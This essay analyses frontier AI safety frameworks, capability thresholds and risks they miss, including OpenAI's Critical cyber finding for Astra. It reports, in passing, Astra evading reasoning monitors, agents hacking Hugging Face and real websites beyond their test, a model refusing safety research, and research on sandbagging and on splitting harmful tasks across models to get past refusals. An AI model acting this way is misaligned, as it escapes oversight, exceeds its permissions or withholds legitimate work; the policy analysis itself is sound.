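# Risks That AI Safety Thresholds Do Not Measure, and the Use of Judgement to Catch Them

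## How capability thresholds and triggers work

Companies that build the most capable AI models, called frontier models, publish documents explaining how they will keep those models from causing a catastrophe. These documents have different names (responsible scaling policy, preparedness framework, frontier safety framework) but much the same design. A developer picks a few abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, and states in advance how much of each ability is too much. That level is the capability threshold. The developer then tests its new models, and if one has reached a threshold, the developer must put certain protections in place before continuing. The rule that requires this action when a threshold is crossed is called the trigger.

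Developers test for the dangers they have listed, so they can miss others. Some frameworks therefore include a judgement clause, which allows or requires named people to act on a concern that no test addresses. How much such a clause needs to cover depends on how the tests and thresholds work.

### From threat model to safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows the sequence well because OpenAI names the documents and the people responsible at nearly every step. OpenAI applied Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, to its GPT-6 Astra model in the summer of 2026.

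Work on a threshold begins with a threat model, which is a specific account of who or what could cause harm with an AI model and by what steps. One threat model in cybersecurity is that attackers use an AI model to automate their operations and so carry out more of them. Another is that the AI model itself gets past OpenAI's controls on it. OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, it considers only harm that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

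OpenAI derives thresholds from each threat model and states them in words. A model reaches the High level if it would significantly widen existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical level if it would open a new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model with High capability. For a model with Critical capability, it also requires them during development, whether or not it plans to release the model, and it commits to halting further development until it has specified a Critical standard of protection.

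Capability thresholds are written descriptions that can't be tested directly, so testers use indicators, which are things they can measor watch as signs of danger, most often test scores. A framework's indicator set is all the indicators it commits its developer to using. OpenAI relies mainly on automated tests, which it acknowledges are proxies. Each test has a score, set in advance, that suggests a model may have reached a threshold. OpenAI backs these tests up with "deep dives", such as attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or assessments by outside evaluators.

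A model that refuses dangerous requests will look harmless in a test, so testers have to draw out the most it can do, which is called elicitation. OpenAI tests at the highest capability settings, on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and with the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks). Even so, OpenAI regards each round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model.

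The scores then go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a deep dive. It does not rely on the scores alone, since OpenAI also calls for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". A decision that is more or less cautious than the indicators require is an override. The group makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides under the oversight of a board committee.

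If the model has crossed a capability threshold, staff match each route to harm with the safeguards meant to block it, and estimate the remaining risk. A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk, such as limiting access, monitoring use, or preventing theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). OpenAI plans separately for malicious users and for misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions.

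### Where the approach came from and who uses it

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy dates from 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy defined capability levels, set required protections for each, and committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before reaching the next level. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published the same year, listed this approach first among nine recommended processes. OpenAI followed on 18 December with a framework that already included "unknown risk identification" among its processes (AGORA, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*). Other developers also wrote policies, and the nonprofit evaluator METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, found that commitments to halt development were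 among their common features.

The policies have loosened since, at least at Anthropic. In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was still a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, of February 2026, split that commitment into the company's own plans and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. The current version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, lists both in a table beside the thresholds. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans whatever its rivals do, but it does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone. It argues that if one careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the world may end up less safe. Google DeepMind (2025) has moved towards finer gradations. Version 3.1 of its Frontier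 Safety Framework, of 17 April 2026, added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains to the existing critical levels.

According to GovAI, the companies' documents served as a foundation for laws including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. California has required large developers to publish frameworks since January 2026, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). OpenAI (2026) responded to the California and EU rules on 28 May with a second document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and kept the Preparedness Framework for its own purposes. The new document depends on legal thresholds of computing power that the Preparedness Framework lacks, and the two may define catastrophic risk differently, so readers need both to know what OpenAI has promised.

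### Astra and the Critical cyber threshold

The clearest case so far of a trigger at work began on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model meets that threshold if it can find flaws unknown to the software's makers and turn them into working attacks ("zero-day exploits"), at all levels of severity, in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High.

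"Cannot rule out" is weaker than "has crossed", but OpenAI acted on it. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls, tightened network and tool access, and monitored every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered, and that the largest planned training run was on hold. The threshold did not cause all of the slowdown. OpenAI had also stopped some training for two weeks after a separate incident in which its AI agents broke into systems at the company Hugging Face during a test.

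OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. The evidence shows how much a test can differ from the threshold it is meant to measure. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but the threshold concerns unknown flaws, and OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training. Its staff therefore built a new set of 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built a complete attack that ran commands on the host computer once someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go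 from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

This is strong evidence of dangerous skill, but it is narrower than the definition, which refers to "many" critical systems and "all severity levels". OpenAI published no score that separates High from Critical, and reached its conclusion by weighing the results together. That judgement was cautious, but the procedure does not guarantee that future ones will be.

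The safeguards covered both development and release. Inside the company, OpenAI isolated Astra's workloads, encrypted saved copies of the model, and required it to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. For outside users, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more firmly. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into cyber misuse, compared with 59% for Sol. Because Astra still did not refuse about one attempt in twelve, OpenAI added further layers, including automated filters and, at first, limits on who could use the most advanced cyber functions. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

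OpenAI had already judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release when it formally placed the model at the Critical level, and it announced both decisions together. The promised halt in development was therefore never a full stop. One of the safeguards, monitoring of the model's written reasoning, had also become weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol did and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to try.

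The framework had become outdated. In version 2, OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level, but in August 2026 the company was still promising a revision. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still working on a framework for the safety documentation it now wants before large training runs continue.

### Why developers commit in advance

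One practical reason to set thresholds in advance, rather than decide what to do once each model is finished, is that safeguards take months to build, and a threshold gives engineers and managers something to build towards. OpenAI says it wrote its framework to help plan what it would do as capabilities emerged. It gives the example of June 2025, when it began strengthening protections as its models approached the High level in biology.

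Commercial pressure is the more serious reason to set thresholds before testing. Developers who wait for the test results to decide how to respond will have a finished product to release and competitors close behind. A rule they published before a release depended on it is harder to relax. Anthropic counts this "forcing function" among its policy's past successes, since safety work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

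The company that makes the rule can also rewrite it, as Anthropic did in February 2026. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival. Both companies were still working on the problem on 30 November 2026. That day, OpenAI proposed shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*, and Anthropic said it had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

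A published threshold also gives outsiders something to check. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. To reach these conclusions, METR needed a private version of the risk report and a good deal of unpublished data, which most critics will never have.

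Vague wording makes thresholds even harder to check. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critique of the 2025 text, calls the High cyber threshold vague and says nobody can tell what level of assurance would suffice. Anthropic has had the same difficulty with its own thresholds. In February 2026 it wrote that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

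### Misses, false alarms and the limits of a clean result

An indicator can miss a real danger, or it can raise a false alarm when there is no danger.

| | Indicators give a signal | Indicators give no signal |
|---|---|---|
| **Danger is real** | Correct alarm | Miss |
| **No danger** | False alarm | Correct all-clear |

OpenAI wants its tests to have high precision and high recall, two standard measures calculated from the table. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, or correct alarms ÷ (correct alarms + false alarms). Recall is the share of real dangers that set off an alarm, or correct alarms ÷ (correct alarms + misses). For a given test, raising one usually lowers the other. A lower pass mark catches more real dangers but also raises more false alarms, and alarms are disruptive, as the paused training runs at OpenAI show.

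Anthropic's first policy had something close to a false alarm built into its rules. It treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stronger protections. In October 2024 Anthropic made this ability a prompt for further testing instead, because it had concluded that the ability, at the level it had specified, did not justify those protections. In the same revision it stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because they "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative". Poor elicitation can also cause tests to miss a capability. Anthropic admitted that year that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, though it thought the resulting error was probably small.

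Misses are the harder error to study because, at the time of the test, a miss looks the same as a correct all-clear. Better elicitation and tests can reduce misses only among the listed dangers. OpenAI's goal of high recall applies to thresholds in its tracked categories, so a set of tests could catch every crossing of those thresholds and still give no signal about a hazard nobody had listed. A result below every threshold shows only that the testers did not find the listed dangers. Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, when a model scores below the marks set for the automated tests, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks High or Critical capability and recommend no further action.

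## Risks left off the list, and how frameworks search for them

A developer tests for a danger only after someone has put it on the list, and OpenAI publishes its rules for doing that. Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets all of five criteria:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a chain of causes leading from the capability to severe harm.
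2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: a believable threat model ends in harm on the very large scale that the framework covers.
4. Net new: without frontier AI, using tools such as those of 2021, the same kind of attacker could not cause the same harm at that scale or cost.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people suffer the harm as soon as it occurs, or no feasible remedy can stop it.

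The measurability criterion is the one most likely to keep a serious danger off the list. Researchers may be able to describe how a model could cause a catastrophe without knowing how to test whether a given model has the ability to do it. That danger could be plausible, severe, new and irreversible and still be left off. OpenAI's wording leaves some room, because it requires only that a test can be built, not that one already exists, but it still excludes a danger that nobody yet knows how to test for.

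OpenAI, for example, tracked nuclear and radiological threats in 2023 and stopped in April 2025. It said that a bomb-maker needs classified expertise and scarce materials, and that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The scarcity of materials is a reason to think the risk is low. Secrecy also hinders bomb-makers, but it keeps OpenAI from fully measuring the risk. OpenAI gave these reasons together, so readers cannot tell whether it thought the danger was small or only hard to test.

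Developers can also narrow a listed category to the part that is easier to measure. The automated-research threshold in Anthropic's current policy covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now the company tests only for AI research. One reason it gives is that AI research is "more tractable to assess". Its better reason is that faster AI research could quickly bring on the other dangers.

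Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, sets out different criteria for choosing threat models. Anthropic looks for threats that combine high damage with high likelihood, and in which AI has a clear role beyond that of other technologies. It does not require a danger to be measurable, and sees more reason to focus on prevention where early warning signs are hard to get. Its list therefore includes new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, which it calls "an inherently uncertain threat model". But Anthropic also checks each scenario against history, which puts dangers without precedent at a disadvantage, because it gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern.

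OpenAI puts some of the dangers that fail its criteria into Research Categories. There are five:

- long-range autonomy, or carrying out a long and harmful series of actions without human direction
- sandbagging, or performing differently in safety tests from how the model performs in real use
- autonomous replication and adaptation, or surviving, copying itself and resisting shutdown
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving overseers
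- nuclear and radiological threats

OpenAI measures Tracked Categories at each major release and prepares safeguards for when a model crosses a threshold. For Research Categories, it promises to develop threat models and tests, share summaries where feasible, and have its Safety Advisory Group consider whether the findings warrant changes. It lists "potential" responses but sets no thresholds that would trigger them. The forum critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* adds that it is unclear whether or when OpenAI will measure these capabilities, and that OpenAI promises to publish results only for the Tracked Categories.

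### How the lists have changed

OpenAI's treatment of persuasion shows how much the criteria can matter. In its December 2023 framework, which AGORA reproduces, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. A model would reach the Critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, and OpenAI described such a model as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". OpenAI removed the category in April 2025.

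OpenAI's reasons were that many of the problems of AI persuasion needed society-wide solutions and that the category did not fit its definition of severe harm. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Axios in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* that the framework was meant "to focus on catastrophic risks". This is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI had written sixteen months earlier about controlling nation-states. Perhaps this is because OpenAI measures severe harm in deaths, injuries and dollars, and an election can be stolen without many deaths or injuries or much financial loss.

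When OpenAI removed the persuasion category, its recent models had already reached "medium" for persuasion, according to Axios. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could not release a model that remained above medium after safeguards, so persuasion was one level away from holding up a release. The timing does not show a commercial motive, and the forum critique supports the removal, though it is scathing about much of the new framework. But OpenAI had also tested for deception and social engineering under the persuasion heading. In 2025 it listed those abilities only under Research Categories, where no threshold applies to them.

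In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added a similar risk, harmful manipulation, to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new threshold concerns models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings. Google DeepMind said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people.

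GovAI found that version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, removed radiological and nuclear risks and all references to cyber operations without giving a reason. GovAI guessed that Anthropic now thought these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Cyber operations had only ever been a capability under "active assessment", not a full category, so removing them changed less than it might suggest. Still, a legislative framework that Anthropic published names offensive cyber operations among the catastrophic risks to prioritise. In April 2026, Anthropic also withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability, although the company's policy had no cyber threshold.

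The same rewrite added sabotage, in which an AI model with extensive access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions. Anthropic did give reasons for this addition in the February Risk Report. It was concerned about sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a later global catastrophe by half or more, for instance by altering the results of safety research. It also expected work on sabotage to give it early experience of problems it would meet in other threat models. The current policy calls the category "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings".

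### Closed and open lists in law

Lawmakers have had to make the same choice. California's SB 53 has a closed list. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a fixed set of things:

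- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The statute's definition sets a far lower threshold for harm than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but the harm has to come about in one of the listed ways. The definition would probably exclude both a manipulation campaign that ended in mass violence and damage that built up over many small incidents. A closed list has the advantage that companies and courts can tell what it covers. Anthropic does not use this definition in its own policy, where it reserves the term for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It deals with the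 statute in a separate document.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can use to show compliance with the EU AI Act, requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also list other risks that their model could pose, starting from broad kinds of harm such as harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They then analyse the nature and sources of each risk and decide which are systemic, meaning roughly that they come from the most capable models and could do harm on a large scale.

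OpenAI wrote its May 2026 Frontier Governance Framework to meet both sets of rules. The framework describes a broad process for identifying risks, but so far the open list has produced only the four categories the Code already names. OpenAI may have considered others and found them too small, but its account of the process mentions no rejected candidates. If OpenAI published any candidates it rejected, outsiders could judge whether it had searched seriously.

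The law put manipulation back on OpenAI's list, but OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and has set no risk tiers (its term here for graded levels of capability) that could trigger a response. It argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it, because much of the danger lies in how people use a model. That is reasonable for influence campaigns, which a company can often recognise only from patterns across many accounts, but it means OpenAI would learn of the danger only after release.

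| | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Anthropic, current policy (2026) | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tiers | Thresholds | Named | Named |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | Named, no specific tiers | Absent | Named | Named |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tiers | Absent | Named, if without human oversight | Named |
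| Manipulation | Absent | Named, no tiers | Absent | Absent | Named |
| Loss of control | Mostly research only | Tiers, mostly exploratory | Threshold | Named | Named |

### Ways of searching for new risks

Developers have several ways to look for dangers that are not on their lists. One is open-ended red teaming, in which testers attack or explore a model without a fixed set of questions. A developer recruits people with varied expertise, gives them the model and its tools, and asks them to record anything surprising. Staff then try to reproduce each finding, assess whether it could lead to severe harm, and, if so, write a threat model and a repeatable test. The EU Code calls for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviours. OpenAI's two frameworks, by contrast, mention expert red teaming mainly as a way to confirm what other tests have found about a listed danger.

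Expert elicitation can be done without a finished model. The organisers ask specialists how AI could cause a disaster in their field. They ask each specialist separately at first, so that the specialists do not simply agree with one another. The specialists write out the steps, estimate how likely each one is, and revise their answers after seeing what others wrote. A structured set of prompts helps them look beyond familiar scenarios. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) provides one that describes risks along seven dimensions, including intent, reach and linearity, and then maps the path from an initial hazard to the harm. The paper's six examples include environmental risk, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists, and it treats gradual and sudden loss of control separately.

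Incident review starts after something has gone wrong. Investigators establish what happened, search the records for similar cases, and ask whether any existing threat model would have predicted it. If none would have, the list may need a new entry. *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's critical review of the company's August 2026 report, describes one such case. A model in one of Anthropic's evaluations had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents it hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this late, and only because similar events at OpenAI prompted it to search its records.

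Reviewers also have to decide which oddities to look into. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was less likely to investigate failures that were rare and had "no clear path to catastrophe". Any company with limited staff has to prioritize in some similar way. But the first sign of an unlisted danger may well be a rare failure that could lead to catastrophe in a way nobody has worked out yet, and reviewers who prioritize this way would tend to pass over it.

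In horizon scanning, staff look further ahead by regularly reading new research, forecasts and reports of misuse. They record weak signals and decide whether to drop each one, study it further or propose it for the list. OpenAI made this one of the five main elements of its 2023 framework, under the name "unknown unknowns", and conceded there that its list of tracked risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive". According to AGORA's copy of the text, the Preparedness team was to watch for new categories and report monthly to the Safety Advisory Group, company leadership and the board. Anyone proposing a new category had to supply draft wording and the evidence for and against it. Leadership would decide, and the board could overrule the decision. The team could ask for an urgent review if a risk developed quickly.

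The procedure was good on paper because it gave named people the job of finding risks the tests missed and a way to add them to the list. Its public results are thin. Axios reported that the April 2025 revision was the first since the framework appeared, so the process added nothing to the published list for sixteen months. The revision added sandbagging as a Research Category, but OpenAI did not credit the process with finding it, and it dropped the "unknown unknowns" element at the same time. The forum critique welcomed the removal, saying the element had never made sense and OpenAI had ignored it. If OpenAI did ignore it, the episode is little evidence about whether horizon scanning works. It does show that a company can promise a search without outsiders being able to see whether it took place.

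GovAI's count implies that twelve companies had frameworks by early 2026. The remaining commitments to search for new risks are uneven, even between the two best-known companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to reviewing its Tracked Categories periodically and consulting outside experts where appropriate. Its Frontier Governance Framework goes further, listing literature reviews, market analyses, expert consultation, monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents as sources for risk assessments. Anthropic requires each Risk Report to state how the company chose its threat models, but its policy sets up no standing search for new ones.

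Evidence that any of these methods finds new catastrophic risks comes from individual cases, and most of those concern surprising behaviour, not new categories of danger. In one case reported by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 4.5 before its release and found that it sometimes refused to help with safety research for dubious reasons. Anthropic's own staff had not noticed this, and Anthropic judged the refusals rare and easy to get around. It also reported that the problems it saw in ordinary use had generally appeared in testing before release. This suggests that testing catches most common problems, but a catastrophic failure would probably be rare, so ordinary use gives few chances to observe one.

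### Short lists and long lists

The main argument for a short list is that attention is limited. Anthropic's researchers study child safety, users' delusions, effects on jobs and much else, but the company concentrates on a few dangers in its Risk Reports to avoid "spreading ourselves thin". A team that studies one danger closely can build better tests and safeguards, and some of these help against other dangers too. For example, security that prevents the theft of a model's weights protects against whatever a thief might have done with them.

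OpenAI made a more ambitious argument in 2023, when it described its categories as the smallest set of "tripwires" that would catch any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. The idea is that many disasters depend on the same few abilities, so a developer can watch for those abilities without predicting each disaster. This is the strongest argument for a short list, and it partly addresses the worry about missing categories. But it works only for disasters that someone has envisioned or that need the same abilities.

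A short list also makes triggers workable. If a category has no test and no threshold, a developer under pressure to release can easily decide it does not apply. Adding ten vague categories to a framework might make it look more thorough without changing what the company does.

The argument against listing specific dangers is that people come to treat them as the only ones. Mowshowitz raises this concern about Anthropic's August 2026 report. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists the report's three threat models as misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the report leaves out cyber risks. He accepts that they may not be catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks a developer has to deal with them in practice. He also objects that Anthropic's misalignment threat model focuses on intentional harm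 and leaves out sloppy code and honest mistakes. He argues that most of the harm in the events at OpenAI leading up to the Hugging Face break-in was incidental to what the AI agents were trying to do. A list can therefore include the right category but define it too narrowly to catch future accidents.

Anthropic lists eight pathways by which a misaligned model could cause catastrophe and explains why each is unlikely to succeed. Mowshowitz also argues that, because Anthropic designed its defences with those eight in mind, their success against the eight is weak evidence that they would stop a ninth. He borrows this idea from machine learning, where researchers hold back some examples during training because good performance on examples a system has already seen reveals little about how it will handle new ones. Outsiders could supply a fairer test by writing pathways that the company had not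 seen when it built its defences.

This objection is strongest when a company draws a broad conclusion from a short list of risks. In February 2026, Anthropic judged the risk to be low for each of its priority threat models and, with that in mind, concluded that its continued development and deployment of AI passed a cost-benefit test for society. It added a caveat about the accelerating pace of AI progress. But society also bears the risks that Anthropic left off the list, and low risk in the four categories it chose is weak evidence about the size of the others.

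## Capabilities that are dangerous only in combination

Even if a developer's list included every dangerous capability, testing them one at a time could miss the danger they pose in combination. Most serious harms take several steps, and an attacker has to succeed at all of them. A model that helps a little with each step can help a great deal with the whole project while staying below every threshold.

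### Why small improvements multiply

Suppose a harmful project has four independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The chance of completing the project is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. If a model raises the chance at each step to 70%, the overall chance becomes 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%, almost four times as high. If the developer had set a threshold of 80% for each step, the model would have stayed below all four.

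The effect grows with the number of steps. In a ten-step project, the same improvement makes success 29 times as likely, though the chance of success only rises from 0.1% to 2.8%.

The steps in a real project are rarely independent, because a skilled group tends to do well at all of them and an unskilled group badly. Suppose half of all groups have an 80% chance of success at each step and the other half have a 20% chance. The average is still 50%, but the chance that a randomly chosen group completes the project is 20.6%, more than three times the result of multiplying the averages. If a model then raises the skilled groups to 90% and the unskilled groups to 50%, the average at each step is 70%, as before, and the overall chance is 35.9%. Correlation therefore makes the project more likely to succeed, with or without the model, but reduces the model's relative effect.

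One step may also remain a bottleneck. If the model raises the chance of success at three steps from 50% to 70% but the fourth stays at 5%, the project's overall chance is still below 2%. Even if the other three steps were certain to succeed, the overall chance would be only 5%. But a later model that improved only the fourth step, from 5% to 50%, would make the project ten times as likely to succeed. A developer that doesn't know which step is the bottleneck could easily overlook that improvement.

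| | Without the model | With the model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent steps | 6.25% | 24.0% | 3.8 times |
| Half the groups skilled, half unskilled | 20.6% | 35.9% | 1.7 times |
| All steps succeed or fail together | 50% | 70% | 1.4 times |
| Independent steps, one stuck at 5% | 0.6% | 1.7% | 2.7 times |

### Combined abilities, models and agents

Sometimes one model has all the abilities. A cyberattack may require social engineering (deceiving people into helping the attacker) as well as breaking into software, but OpenAI has had no separate threshold for persuasion since April 2025. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) criticise developers' frameworks for treating capabilities in isolation. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and estimated how much the AI of late 2025 would add to the expected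 damage. The largest relative increase was in simple phishing (tricking people with deceptive messages), partly because AI could personalise the emails. They had no suitable test of social engineering, so they inferred its effect from tests of hacking.

An attacker can also combine several models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, noted that many harmful tasks consist of a hard but harmless part and an easy but harmful part. An attacker can have a frontier model do the hard part and give the part it would refuse to a weaker open model that couldn't do the whole task alone. The researchers tested pairs of models on 300 tasks that required writing working code with a deliberate security flaw, and gave each model the part that suited it. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B each succeeded on about 3% of the tasks or fewer alone, but on 43%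 together.

That was the most striking pair. Another weak model, Mistral 7B, had a success rate of 24% alone and 50% with Opus. The questions were artificial, GPT-4 marked the answers, and all these models are long out of date. But splitting the work within a single model helped little or not at all, so the gain came from combining models. Success also generally rose as either model improved. The frontier model did only harmless work, so testing whether it refuses harmful requests would have revealed no problem. Even if a developer's tests show no danger, the result can become outdated when another company releases a model that complements the developer's own.

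Attackers can sometimes do harm by combining safe-looking answers from a single model. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, argue that making a model resist hostile prompts is not enough, because answers that look safe can still leak unsafe information. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) found that models gave more usable help when testers split a harmful project into innocent-looking tasks than when they stated its purpose. For example, Claude Sonnet 4's score for usable help rose from 1.25 to 2.03. These results support the argument in the essay *AI safety is not a model property* that defences against misuse must be mainly outside the model.

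The danger can also depend on what a model is connected to. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, point out that an AI agent may gain access to new tools while it is running, which lets it do things nobody assessed beforehand. When agents work together, things can go wrong even if each does its job as specified. Two companies' agents may interpret the same "deadline" differently, or pricing agents may end up colluding. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied groups of agents that competed for resources, handed work to one another or made joint decisions, and found failures that safeguards on individual agents could not prevent. Most of these failures are far less serious than the mass-casualty events that safety frameworks cover. The failures show that testers can't predict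 how a group will behave from tests of its members, but they don't show that a group of today's agents could cause a catastrophe.

### End-to-end tests

The most direct remedy is to test the whole task, and developers already do some of this. Part of OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity concerns complete attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes biological and chemical tests built around long tasks with many bottlenecks. It also reports that the model could combine knowledge from different fields in ways relevant to biological weapons.

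End-to-end tests can detect improvements that tests of single skills miss. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular compared the model with its predecessor. The older model already scored 94% on one set of single-skill challenges and 85% on another. Astra scored 100% on both, so neither set can measure further progress. Astra also completed a longer scenario that no earlier OpenAI model had solved.

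A model may need to improve only slightly at each step of an attack to become much more likely to complete the whole attack. In a simulated attack on a company network by the UK AI Security Institute, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, and a later version in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. If the steps were independent and equally hard, the success rate at each step would only have to rise from about 96.3% to 98.4% to produce that change. Few tests of a single skill could reliably detect such a small difference. Ten attempts per version are too few to be sure that the later version was better.

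Tests of single skills can overstate a danger too. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026) found that leading AI systems could find and exploit flaws in realistic networks but often failed at the chains of steps that followed a break-in. In biology, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that, on work done at a computer, novices with AI outperformed novices with only the internet and even experts. But Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) found a different result for laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models on tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. After eight weeks, 5.2% of the AI group had completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

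The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, but only four people in it completed the whole sequence of tasks, compared with five in the group without AI. One reason may be that the models often gave wrong answers on a core task, analysing genetic sequences, which held people up at that step. So few people finished that the results are compatible with AI making completion about 2.6 times as likely, or much less likely. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about those available now.

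The trial also cost $1.9 million and took a team of four over a year, according to one of the researchers (METR, 2026). Four new frontier models came out while it was running. The researcher proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests that developers run on every model. That would be reasonable when a company can tighten safeguards after release, but not for a model whose weights anyone can download.

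The main limitation of an end-to-end test is that it covers only the route its designers chose. The trial directly addressed one threat model, novices doing laboratory work, and provided little evidence about teams of experts designing something new. Success in the laboratory is also only part of causing an outbreak. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with only a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak.

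### Aggregate scores

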